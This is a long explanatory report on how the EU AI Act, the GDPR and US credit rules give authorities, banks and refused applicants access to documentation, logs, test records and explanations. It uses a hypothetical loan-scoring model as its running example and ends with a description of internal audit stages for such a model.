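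The test records are probably the most useful part of the file for someone checking the provider. The file must contain the metrics used to measure potentially discriminatory impacts, the test logs, and all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. A report signed before the sale records what the provider had measured by then, which makes it harder to pick a flattering test afterwards. A provider that ran twenty tests and filed one report would breach the rule, but an authority would need evidence of the other nineteen to prove it.

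The provider still chooses the performance metrics. Annex IV requires it to explain why they are appropriate, but sets no limit on how much results may differ between groups. A model can approve two groups at the same rate while making more mistakes about one of them, so the choice of metric can determine whether the file shows a problem.

Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form for the file. The Omnibus extended this option to small mid-caps, which are somewhat larger companies. The form must still cover the headings in Annex IV.

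Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation and the documentation of its quality management system for ten years after the system goes on sale. The article doesn't mention the datasets. The provider decides how long to keep those in its own data management procedures, so an authority that inspects the system in the eighth year may be unable to check the description of the training data against the data itself.

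### Logs

High-risk systems must also record events automatically while they run. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, these logs must help identify when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, and help providers monitor it after sale and deployers monitor its operation. The article specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when someone used the system, which database it searched, which inputs produced a match, and who verified the result. For other systems, the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record, according to the aai-institute's *Record-keeping*.

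A loan model's log could therefore contain every applicant's inputs and score, or only times, version numbers and error messages. With the fuller log and data on group membership, a supervisor could run a regression like the one in the Apple Card case. The thinner log would show little more than which version was in use. An authority might argue that a log is inadequate if it cannot help identify discrimination, since the relevant risks include those to fundamental rights. The provider could reply that storing less personal data protects applicants.

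Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If the model runs on the bank's own computers, the provider may have no logs to hand over. Six months is short for lending, where defaults can take years to appear, but banks must keep their logs as part of the records financial services law already requires, which may mean keeping them longer. The Earnest settlement is more specific about what the company must record.

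### Monitoring and incidents

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how the system performs after sale, and to use it to check that the system still complies. The data may come from deployers or other sources. The provider sets out its method in a monitoring plan, which forms part of the technical file.

The original Act required the Commission to set a binding common template for these plans. The Omnibus replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. According to its preamble, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's official database of law, this is because providers should be free to fit monitoring to their organisation. An authority can still check whether a provider followed its own plan, but the plan itself may be weak, and plans from different providers will be harder to compare.

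If monitoring or a complaint uncovers a serious incident, the provider must report it under Article 73. The definition, given in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, covers deaths and serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Discrimination against loan applicants could be such a breach. If a bank that builds its own model already reports incidents under equivalent EU rules, it has to report only the rights breaches under the AI Act (activeMind.legal, *Article 73*).

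The provider must report the incident once it establishes that the system caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and normally within 15 days of learning of it. It must then investigate. Until it has told the authority, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes.

These reporting rules suit accidents better than discrimination. People notice a death without any analysis, but a pattern in refusals appears only when someone compares groups, so a provider that never compares them has nothing to report. In such a case, the authority's best evidence may be monitoring data from which the provider should have noticed the pattern. The European Commission was due to issue guidance on incident reporting by 2 August 2025 and published a draft on 26 September, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious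 AI incidents* (2025).

### Access to data, code and the system

Article 21 requires the provider to give a competent authority, on reasoned request, all the information needed to demonstrate compliance, including any logs the provider controls. Article 74 goes further by giving market surveillance authorities full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data where they need it for their tasks, remotely if appropriate. This is disclosure in the sense Busuioc and colleagues use. The authority can check the data to see whether, for example, young applicants are as well represented as the provider claims in the documentation.

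An authority can access source code only if it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. It must also have exhausted tests and checks based on the provider's data and documents, or found them insufficient. The 2021 draft contained only the first condition, so the final Act protects providers' source code more.

The extra condition may restrict authorities less than it seems to, because a machine learning system's behaviour depends not only on its code but also on the parameters it learned in training. Article 74 does not mention these parameters, but another part of the Act lets notified bodies, the independent organisations that assess some high-risk systems before sale, obtain trained models and their parameters once other means have failed.

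A market surveillance authority that wants to test a working system would probably rely on general product law, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, which lets authorities inspect without notice, acquire samples under a false identity, and reverse-engineer them. The AI Act applies these powers to AI systems and lets authorities use them remotely. With a working copy of the loan model, the supervisor could run paired applications through it, which would probably reveal more about discrimination than reading the code.

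The bank holds the records of real applicants, and the right to full access in Article 74 covers only material that providers hold. But the Act extends authorities' general powers under product law to deployers such as the bank, and the bank's supervisor has its own powers under financial law.

The Omnibus puts the Commission's AI Office in charge of some systems, mainly those built on a general-purpose AI model from the same company or group, and those within very large online platforms and search engines. The AI Office can order a company to give access to its system, explain it and preserve data. During an inspection, its officials can enter premises, copy records, question staff and record their answers. A company that refuses faces periodic penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day. The inspectors can therefore check the company's explanations against its records,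 as New York's regulator did.

The exceptions include systems that banks themselves provide. If an AI company built the loan model on its own general-purpose model and sold it to the bank, the AI Office would supervise the AI company and the national supervisor would supervise the bank. Each authority would hold part of the evidence, and the Act requires them to cooperate.

### Records of bias testing

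Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for biases that are likely to lead to discrimination, and to take measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. To find out whether the loan model's provider did so, the supervisor could start with the signed test reports. It could check that they predate the sale and use the logs to confirm that they concern the version that scored applicants. The list of changes in the technical file would show whether the provider altered the model after the last test. The supervisor could also use the testing data to recalculate the accuracy figures for each group. The risk management records might show whether anyone considered inputs that can stand in for ethnicity, such as a postcode.

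A test for ethnic bias usually requires data on ethnicity, or an estimate of it, and EU data protection law restricts the use of such data. Article 4a, which the Omnibus inserted, allows providers of high-risk systems to use such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and their records must explain why. If the loan model's provider claims to have tested with real data on ethnicity, the supervisor can ask for this explanation. If there is none, the provider has broken the conditions for using the data, though this would not prove that the test never happened.

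The provider must also delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. This protects the people in the dataset but makes the test harder to check. A supervisor who arrives after the deletion can read the provider's report but can't repeat the calculation, and would need to design a new test with other data.

Article 4a allows the bank to test for bias too, but does not require it to. The bank's own choices matter because it may set the score needed for approval or let staff override the model. Even complete records from the provider would show only that the provider had looked for bias in the model and what it found, not that the bank's decisions complied with discrimination law.

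### Equality bodies and confidentiality

An applicant who suspects discrimination may go to an equality body, a public body that promotes equal treatment and helps victims of discrimination. Article 77 gives public authorities and bodies that supervise or enforce fundamental rights law a right to documentation created under the Act. Before the Omnibus, they could request it directly and only had to inform the market surveillance authority, as activeMind.legal's *Article 77* shows. Now they must ask that authority, which provides the documentation or, where necessary, gets it from the provider or deployer.

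The change adds an intermediary, which could slow access, although the authority must act without undue delay. It also widens the right, which used to cover only documentation on certain high-risk systems. Bodies that can demand information directly under other laws keep that power. If the documents aren't enough to establish whether a breach occurred, the body can still ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test of a high-risk system, and must be closely involved in it. This may be the most valuable part of the article for a body that cannot test a credit model itself.

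Article 78 requires everyone involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary and must delete it once they no longer need it. These duties govern how authorities handle what they obtain, so a provider should not be able to withhold documents from an authority merely by calling them secret. But the confidentiality rule stops journalists, researchers and applicants from examining the same documents to check whether the authority reached the right conclusion. The AI Office must publish the non-compliance decisions it makes under its new powers, including the company's name and the main content of the decision, but it need not publish the evidence.

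### General-purpose models

Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots, which companies can build into many products. The Commission alone enforces these rules, acting through the AI Office. Providers' duties began in August 2025, but providers of models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026. Providers may rely on a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply.

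Providers must document how they trained and tested their models, and give this technical documentation to the AI Office on request. Open-source models are partly exempt. If a model poses systemic risk, meaning its capabilities could lead to large-scale harm, the provider must also assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has published a template for these reports and said that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

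Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If the answers are insufficient, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. The experts can then compare their results with the provider's, and might discover that the provider never tested for a dangerous capability or that it reported results nobody can reproduce. Unlike Article 92, Article 74 does not expressly cover access to the model for high-risk systems.

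Neither article requires the Commission to publish its requests, so since August 2026 it has been able to question a provider or ask for access to a model without the public knowing.

The bank's national supervisor cannot use these powers. If the loan model depended on another company's general-purpose model, and the supervisor could not finish its investigation without information about that model, the supervisor could ask the AI Office for help. The AI Office would then have 30 days to supply whatever information it considers relevant.

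### What applies now

The Omnibus changed the dates for the rules on classification, technical documentation, logs, retention and cooperation, but not for the chapter on monitoring, incident reports and inspection.

| Rules | Apply from |
| --- | --- |
| Permission to use sensitive data to test for bias (Article 4a) | 27 July 2026 |
| Commission's powers over general-purpose models; right to complain to an authority; chapter on monitoring, incidents and inspection | 2 August 2026 |
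| Classification, files, logs, retention and cooperation for listed uses such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date for incident reports, but the duty covers only high-risk systems, and the article that defines those systems does not yet apply. The same is true of the right to inspect their training data. On the most natural reading, the loan model's provider has nothing to report or hand over under these provisions before December 2027. Until then, authorities can still act against any AI system that presents a risk, as the preamble reproduced by Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou makes clear, but they can't expect to find documentation that meets the Act's specification.

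If the provider lawfully sells its first copy of the loan model before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules apply only once it significantly changes the model's design. Until then, it can keep selling the model to other banks without following those rules. It is unclear whether retraining the model on newer data would count as a significant change, and a provider has a reason to argue that it would not. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

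The legislators postponed the duties because technical standards and national arrangements for supervision and conformity assessment were not ready. In the preamble to the Omnibus, adopted in July 2026, they describe these delays and ask the Commission to make sure that the missing guidance and standards arrive in time. Some national bodies have begun to prepare companies. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, explains in its *Technical documentation guideline* what a technical file should contain and how to keep it, and Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) summarises the duties in *High-risk AI systems*.

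The missing standards affect what an authority can prove. A provider that applies an official standard lists it in the technical file, and an authority can compare the system with the standard. If no standard exists, the provider must describe its own solution in detail. The authority must then decide for itself whether that solution is good enough, and may have to defend its decision in court.

### The 2022 criticism and the final Act

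Busuioc and colleagues wrote that the draft Act was mainly about secrecy, with any disclosure limited and out of public view. They objected that people had no right to obtain information about AI systems, and that the duties fell mostly on providers even when a public authority used the system. The draft required providers to register their high-risk systems in an EU database, but didn't require public authorities to record which systems they used.

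Under the final Act, public authorities must register their use of most high-risk systems before they start, and include summaries of their fundamental rights and data protection impact assessments. Entries on policing, migration and border control go into a section that the public cannot see. Private deployers, such as banks, need not register. Some people affected by individual decisions also have a right to an explanation.

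Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can now complain to a market surveillance authority. The European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* describes complaints from individuals as essential to effective enforcement. The authority must take complaints into account, but the Act does not entitle complainants to see the technical file. The refused applicant could therefore prompt an inspection with little evidence, but might learn little about the result.

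A provider can decide that a system intended for a listed use is not high-risk if the system poses no significant risk. The provider must still register the system in the public database, but since the Omnibus it no longer has to publish a short summary of its reasons there. Authorities can request the full assessment. The loan model's provider cannot use this exemption, because systems that profile people always count as high-risk.

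Other parts of the criticism still apply. The provider monitors its own system and writes the file, and confidentiality keeps most of the evidence from the journalists and academics whom Busuioc and colleagues want to involve. They also worry about short-staffed authorities. The final Act requires member states to provide enough people with a deep understanding of AI, data and fundamental rights, but the delays suggest that this will take time. The description of the Act as mainly about secrecy seems too strong for authorities, which can obtain entire datasets, but it is more accurate for everyone else.

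Söderlund is less troubled by this division. Her 2025 thesis compares the AI Act with EU laws on data protection and online platforms, and finds that the rights to information these laws give individuals are too limited to make AI systems lawful and safe. The laws give oversight bodies far greater rights to information. She argues that if anyone can ensure that AI systems comply, these bodies can, so transparency towards them matters most for enforcement. She does not conclude that the laws will work, because the authorities might give in to political or industry pressure, or lack commitment or funds.

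Her argument explains why the Act can help applicants who never see a technical file. It also shows how much depends on the authority. If the bank's supervisor does nothing, hardly anyone else has the material to notice a breach. The Omnibus requires adequate resources for the AI Office, though subject to the EU's normal budget procedure. The office can recover its costs from a company that has broken the rules, but the public pays for inspections that find nothing wrong.

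## What deployers and affected people are told

Neither the bank that bought the loan model nor the applicant it refused has a right under the AI Act to read the provider's technical file. The bank mostly receives instructions from the provider, and the applicant mostly receives an explanation from the bank. That explanation may rest on the provider's instructions and on a tool from the same provider. If the provider leaves something out, it can therefore also be missing from the applicant's explanation without anyone at the bank noticing.

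### Instructions for use

The current text of the European Commission's *Article 13* requires a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that are concise, complete, correct and clear. These state the system's purpose, the accuracy the provider measured and expects, circumstances that could reduce that accuracy, and known or foreseeable risks to fundamental rights. They also describe how people should oversee the system and what maintenance it needs.

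"Sufficiently transparent" sets an aim but lets the provider choose how to meet it. A model simple enough to read might qualify, as might a black-box model with an explanation tool such as SHAP. The provider must also describe the system's ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable", and its performance for particular groups, but only "when appropriate". A provider might decide that separate figures for women and men are not appropriate for a credit model. It would struggle to defend this to an authority, because the technical file must contain accuracy figures for specific groups. The bank using the model does not see the file and may not know that the figures exist.

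The bank can check some of the instructions for itself. It can compare the stated accuracy with repayments on the loans it makes, although it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. It can check whether its applicants resemble the population the provider describes. Since it runs the model, it can also score invented applications and see how the result and the stated reasons change. After a few years, a bank with good records may know more than the provider about how the model behaves with real customers.

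The bank is much less able to check what happened before the sale. Suppose the provider states in the instructions that it tested the model for bias on 50,000 past applications and found no problem. The bank cannot tell from this how the provider chose the applications, or whether it ran other tests with worse results. Article 13 gives the bank no right to the test reports, data or code. A large bank may be able to negotiate for some of these before it signs a contract, but a small lender probably has less bargaining power.

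### The bank's own duties

The bank has its own duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must follow the instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the model, and make sure the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. If the bank has reason to think the model presents a risk even when staff use it as instructed, it must stop using the model and tell the provider and the authority. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules in financial services law.

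The bank must also tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. One sentence on the application form could probably satisfy this, since the article does not require the bank to give reasons. The sentence is still useful, because people who don't know that a model scored them are unlikely to ask how it did so.

Some deployers must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. They are public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Article 27* lists what the assessment contains: how and how often the deployer will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect, the specific risks to them, the arrangements for human oversight, and what happens if a risk materialises, including how people can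 complain. The deployer must send the results to the market surveillance authority, but the article does not require it to send them to applicants.

Part of this assessment may repeat the provider's account. The bank must consider the information in the instructions when it describes the risks, and in similar cases it may rely on an impact assessment the provider has already done. If the provider overlooked a risk, the bank may overlook it too, and the authority would then hold two documents that agree only because the bank relied on the provider's.

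According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, these three articles apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027. The exemption for models on sale by then covers deployers as well as providers, so a bank that uses one may also be exempt from these duties. Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* calls this a structural gap in the law.

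### "Meaningful information about the logic involved"

People who are refused a loan already have rights under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, which has applied since 2018. Its duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use someone's personal data. For a loan application, the controller is normally the bank.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A controller that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person obtain human intervention, express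 their point of view and contest the decision.

The controller must tell people about such automated decisions when it collects data from them (Article 13) or obtains their data from someone else (Article 14), and later if they ask (Article 15). In each case, it must give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the significance and likely consequences of the processing.

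Lawyers disagreed for years about whether that phrase entitles people to an explanation of a decision made about them. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, argued that it does not. The only mention of a right to obtain an explanation of a decision is in the preamble, which helps courts interpret the law but is not binding by itself. The legislators left explanation off the list of required safeguards in Article 22. The phrase about logic also appears in Article 13, which applies before any decision exists, so Wachter et al. concluded that it could only mean a general description of how the system works.

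Selbst and Powles (2017) replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* that information is meaningful only if it helps the person act on it, for example by contesting a decision. They read Articles 13 to 15 as creating a right to explanation, regardless of what the preamble adds. The question remained open until it reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretation of EU law binds national courts.

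### Who makes the decision when a company sells scores

The CJEU first had to decide who owes people this information when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders scores that predict whether people will repay. A lender refused a loan to an applicant known as OQ, who then asked SCHUFA about the data behind the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

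In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) describes this as the court's first interpretation of Article 22 of the GDPR. The court wanted to avoid a gap in protection. If only the lender's action counted as a decision, the lender would have to explain the score to the applicant, generally without knowing how it was calculated, while the credit agency that did know would not have to explain it.

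*CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, by the lawyer Boardman, explains that the ruling places the duties of Article 22 on the agency as well as the lender. The ruling did not decide whether SCHUFA's scoring was lawful. According to the law firm Michalsons, the case went back to the German court, which had to consider whether a national exemption allowed the scoring.

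In the loan example, if the provider scores applicants on its own computers and the bank almost always follows the score, the provider is in SCHUFA's position and must answer the applicant's questions. If the bank runs the model itself, the bank must answer them. The phrase "draws strongly" sets no threshold, so a bank whose loan officers overturn one score in ten might argue that its decisions are not automated in this sense.

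### What the explanation must contain

Fourteen months after its judgment in SCHUFA's case, the court ruled on what the information must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her automatically as unable to afford it. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The information she received, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good, although the profile behind the refusal apparently rated her as not creditworthy.

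The Vienna court appointed an expert to determine what the agency had to give CK. The expert listed the personal data used for each factor, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information. Most of this is disclosure. CK could have used the formula and the intervals to recalculate her own score, and the other scores would have shown whether the agency really used that formula.

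In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision-making mechanism works and of its result. The controller must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. It cannot refuse on the ground that the calculation is complicated. The explanation must also be concise and intelligible, because its main purpose is to let people contest the decision, which they cannot do effectively without understanding the reasons for it.

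For this reason, the court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. Someone who receives forty pages of weights literally has the logic of the decision but may still not know why they were refused. The ruling does not stop a controller from adding the formula to a readable explanation. A very simple formula, such as the two-input score discussed earlier, might be readable by itself.

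The court suggested that in a case like CK's it could be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed. But many counterfactuals can be true of the same refusal, and the court did not say which one the controller should give. The controller must describe what it "actually applied", which rules out invented explanations more clearly than true ones chosen because they suit the controller.

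The Vienna court had also asked whether the information must allow the person to verify that the decision was based on it. The CJEU did not adopt the expert's list. It pointed out that people can check their own data through their general right of access, and that the agency must explain any difference between the score it gave CK and the one used to refuse her. So CK can demand an explanation of the contradiction, but she could point to it only because the score and the refusal were so obviously at odds. A plausible explanation with a smaller error would have been much harder for her to challenge.

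### When the controller claims a trade secret

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that a trade secret allowed it to withhold further information. The court set out a procedure for such claims. The procedure also covers information about other people, such as the scores the expert wanted.

The controller must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or court. That body must weigh the applicant's interest in access against the interests of the company or the other people concerned, case by case, and decide how much the applicant may see. It should look for a way to inform the applicant without harming others. Austrian law generally excluded access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the court ruled that the GDPR does not permit such a blanket rule.

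When a company claims secrecy, the source material therefore goes to an authority or court that may be able to check it. The authority or court could recalculate CK's score and compare it with others, even if she never saw the formula. But the CJEU asked it only to decide how much access to give, so there is no guarantee that anyone will do the calculation.

CK's case also shows how long a person may have to wait. An Austrian court ruled in her favour in October 2019, and that decision became final. Vienna's city council then refused to enforce it because it thought the agency had already provided enough information. The CJEU gave its judgment in February 2025 and returned the case to Vienna.

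### Proposed changes to the GDPR

Legislators have not yet amended these parts of the GDPR, but the European Commission has proposed changes in a second Digital Omnibus, separate from the one that amended the AI Act. The proposed Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups that opposes the change. *EU Commission unveils Digital Omnibus*, a summary by the law firm Arendt, adds that controllers could charge for some access requests or refuse them if they are clearly unfounded or excessive.

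The member states appear less keen to change Article 22. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft of the member states' first compromise text omitted the amendment to the article. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, sums up that position as protecting trade secrets and weakening data protection. The Council and the European Parliament still have to negotiate the final text, and in mid-November the *Digitaler Omnibus* page of the news site netzpolitik.org still described the changes as planned.

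### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act contains its own right to an explanation. Under *Article 86*, a person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring, recruitment and access to public benefits, except critical infrastructure. It does not cover systems that are high-risk only because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

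Article 86 covers some decisions that Article 22 of the GDPR does not. The deployer's decision only has to be based on the system's output, so a bank cannot avoid Article 86 by having a loan officer review each score. But the article applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, argues that this may limit the article's practical impact. After the ruling in CK's case, fully automated refusals largely fall under the GDPR. The EU's consumer credit directive also lets consumers ask lenders to explain an automated creditworthiness assessment, so Article 86 adds less in lending than in recruitment, for example.

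The deployer has to disclose fairly little. A bank could describe the model's role by saying that it produced a score, which a member of staff considered along with the application. The "main elements" might be low income and short employment. The article does not expressly require the bank to explain how the model turned those facts into a score, although the Act's preamble says the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights.

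Article 86 also brings back part of the problem that the CJEU addressed in SCHUFA's case. The bank must give the applicant an explanation, but the provider may be the only one who knows how the model works, and the article does not require the provider to answer the applicant. The instructions under Article 13 are meant to fill this gap, but how well they do so depends on how well the provider has written them.

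The more natural reading is that the right begins in December 2027, but the date is not entirely clear because Article 86, like the duty to report incidents, started to apply before the rules that classify systems as high-risk. An applicant could argue that the right already exists because the article refers directly to the Act's list of high-risk uses.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

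US lenders must give the principal reasons for refusing credit, whether or not they use a model. They normally notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a completed application, and either include the reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Stating that the applicant failed to reach the required score or did not meet the lender's internal standards is not enough.

In circulars from 2022 and 2023, the CFPB took the position that this duty applies in full to complex models. It is no defence that a lender's model is too opaque for the lender to identify the specific reasons for a refusal. If the real reason is not on the sample form, the lender also cannot tick the closest item instead, as Earnest's employees allegedly did with their drop-down menu.

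The circulars are only guidance, and the CFPB can withdraw guidance without changing the law, as it did with dozens of documents in May 2025. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation require lenders to give specific reasons, and the CFPB's official commentary on the regulation requires those reasons to be the ones the lender actually considered or scored. A lender that gave vague reasons and blamed a complex model would therefore still risk breaking the law even without the circulars.

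The American rule requires less of lenders than the GDPR does, because they do not have to describe their procedure. It is also easier for applicants to use, because they do not have to prove that the decision was automated or know which data protection article to cite.

### What the refused applicant receives

An applicant in the EU could eventually receive several documents about the same refusal, while one in the US would get the letter. The table is for a bank that runs the model itself.

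| Rule | When it arrives | What it might contain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | When the bank collects or obtains the data | A general description of the automated assessment and its consequences |
| AI Act, Article 26 | From December 2027; no fixed moment | A statement that the bank uses a high-risk AI system |
| GDPR, Article 15 | On request, normally within a month | The applicant's own data and score, and an explanation of how the bank used the data to reach the result |
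| AI Act, Article 86 | On request, where no other EU law gives the right | The model's role and the main elements of the decision |
| US credit rules | After the refusal, sometimes on request | Usually up to four principal reasons |

None of these documents contains the provider's test results or other applicants' records. Article 15 of the GDPR gives the applicant the most information, because it alone includes a right to a copy of the data.

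Suppose the bank's data show one year in the current job, but the applicant has been there for eleven. The applicant learns from the explanation that length of employment mattered and can see the mistake in the copy of the data. They can have it corrected, ask for a person to reconsider the application, and go to the data protection authority or a court if the bank refuses. If the data are correct, they can still argue that the bank gave too little weight to a recent change of job within the same profession. The *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium), notes that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or take legal action.

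The same explanation reveals very little about how the bank treats other people. Imagine that 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply, and that the model refuses anyone who has spent less than two years in their current job. It refuses 300 of the women and 200 of the men. All 500 receive a letter that accurately gives length of employment as the reason. A refused woman can confirm the reason from her payslips, but she will not discover that the bank refuses 30% of women and 20% of men.

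She would not discover the gap in refusal rates even if all 500 refused applicants compared their letters. They would count 300 women and 200 men, but they would not know how many women and men had applied, because successful applicants don't get refusal letters. If 1,500 women and 1,000 men had applied, both refusal rates would have been 20%. The bank has the missing numbers, but even with them, finding out whether a gap amounts to unlawful discrimination takes further analysis.

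A single explanation can still be useful evidence. If a woman is told that she would have got the loan as a man, that is direct evidence about her own case and good grounds for investigating other applicants' cases.

### Are individual explanations worth having?

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argue that a person can act on a counterfactual explanation without understanding the model. They therefore wanted companies to offer counterfactuals for all automated decisions, favourable or not, even where a human was involved and the law gave no right to an explanation. Their proposal avoids much of the argument over what Article 22 covers. It also uses applicants' knowledge of their own lives, which no regulator has. For example, an inspector with every record in the bank might never notice that one employment date is wrong.

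In *Slave to the Algorithm?*, Edwards and Veale (2017) are more doubtful. They warn of a "transparency fallacy", in which a right to explanation gives people the impression of control over algorithms but little real control. Most people lack the time, money and expertise to use such a right. Edwards and Veale compare it with consent to data processing, where people formally have a choice but rarely read what they agree to. They also point out that algorithms often cause harm through the way they treat groups, while data protection rights mostly belong to individuals. They think explanations built around one person's case may be useful, but put more hope in duties that apply without a complaint, such as impact assessments, certification and designing systems with data protection in mind.

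CK's case supports both sides. She exposed a contradiction that apparently no authority had found, and won a ruling that helps applicants across the EU. But it took years of litigation over a €10 phone contract, which few people would attempt. Edwards and Veale seem right that a regulator should not count on refused applicants to find systematic problems. Their argument is weaker against using explanations to correct individual mistakes, especially if applicants receive the explanation without having to ask, as they often do in the US.

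Individual rights can also do more when people use them together. Uber drivers have used GDPR access requests to defend their rights as workers, as netzpolitik.org reports in an article on the proposed amendments. The Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data protection rights, according to a European Trade Union Institute study described in the article. The GDPR also lets people authorise a non-profit organisation to complain to an authority on their behalf, so people who receive an explanation do not have to understand it themselves.

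## How a provider audits itself

Refused applicants comparing their letters could not find the gap between women and men because they saw only refusals. The provider's staff have access to the model, its training data and the engineers who built it, so they can look for such a gap before the model scores any customers. Whether they look, and what the company does with the findings, depends on how it organises the work.

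In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) distinguishes two senses of "internal audit". In the loose sense, it is any check by a company's own people, whether or not the company has an audit department. In corporate governance, it is a specific department that reports to the board of directors and evaluates how well the company manages its risks.

### Five stages

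In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, proposed a way for a company to audit a single AI system internally. They drew on practices from aerospace, medical devices and finance. The audit runs during development and ends before launch. It measures the system against the company's own AI principles, and each stage produces documents.

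| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scoping | Establish what the system is for and whom it could harm | Ethical review, social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Find out who built what, and start listing possible failures | Stakeholder map, interview findings |
| Collecting documents | Check that the developers' records are complete | Checklist, model card, datasheet |
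| Testing | Try to make the system fail | Test results, risk chart |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles and plan changes | Remediation plan, design history file, summary report |

For the loan model, scoping would start from the product team's statement of requirements and the company's principles, which might include non-discrimination. The auditors would do little work on the model itself at this stage. They would record how a wrong refusal could affect someone's life and how severe the harm would be. Raji and her co-authors want independent experts and members of marginalised groups to take part, because developers often can't see their own assumptions.

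Mapping relies on interviews. Individually sensible decisions can cause harm in combination. For example, one engineer might drop applicants with incomplete work histories from the training data while another adds length of employment as an input. The auditors also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, an engineering method that lists foreseeable failures and their consequences. The loan model can refuse people who would have repaid or approve people who will default. The auditors should ask which error the company would rather make, which is a question of values, and get the answer in writing.

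They then collect the developers' records. A model card describes how a model was built, what it is for and how it performs for different groups, and a datasheet describes where a dataset came from. Raji and colleagues illustrate the use of a datasheet with a hypothetical photo booth that takes a picture when people smile. Its face dataset was 58% female, which seemed balanced enough, but about 78% of the people in it were 45 or younger. If records are missing, auditors can sometimes write them or make the developers do so. Records written for the audit are weaker evidence of what the developers knew when they made their choices.

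In the testing stage, the auditors feed the model inputs designed to trigger the failures on their list. They could submit paired loan applications, or compare groups across a large set of past applications. The risk chart combines each failure's likelihood, estimated from the tests, with its severity, estimated from the impact assessment. If the auditors found that the model refuses 30% of women and 20% of men, as in the earlier example, that failure would probably go near the top of the chart.

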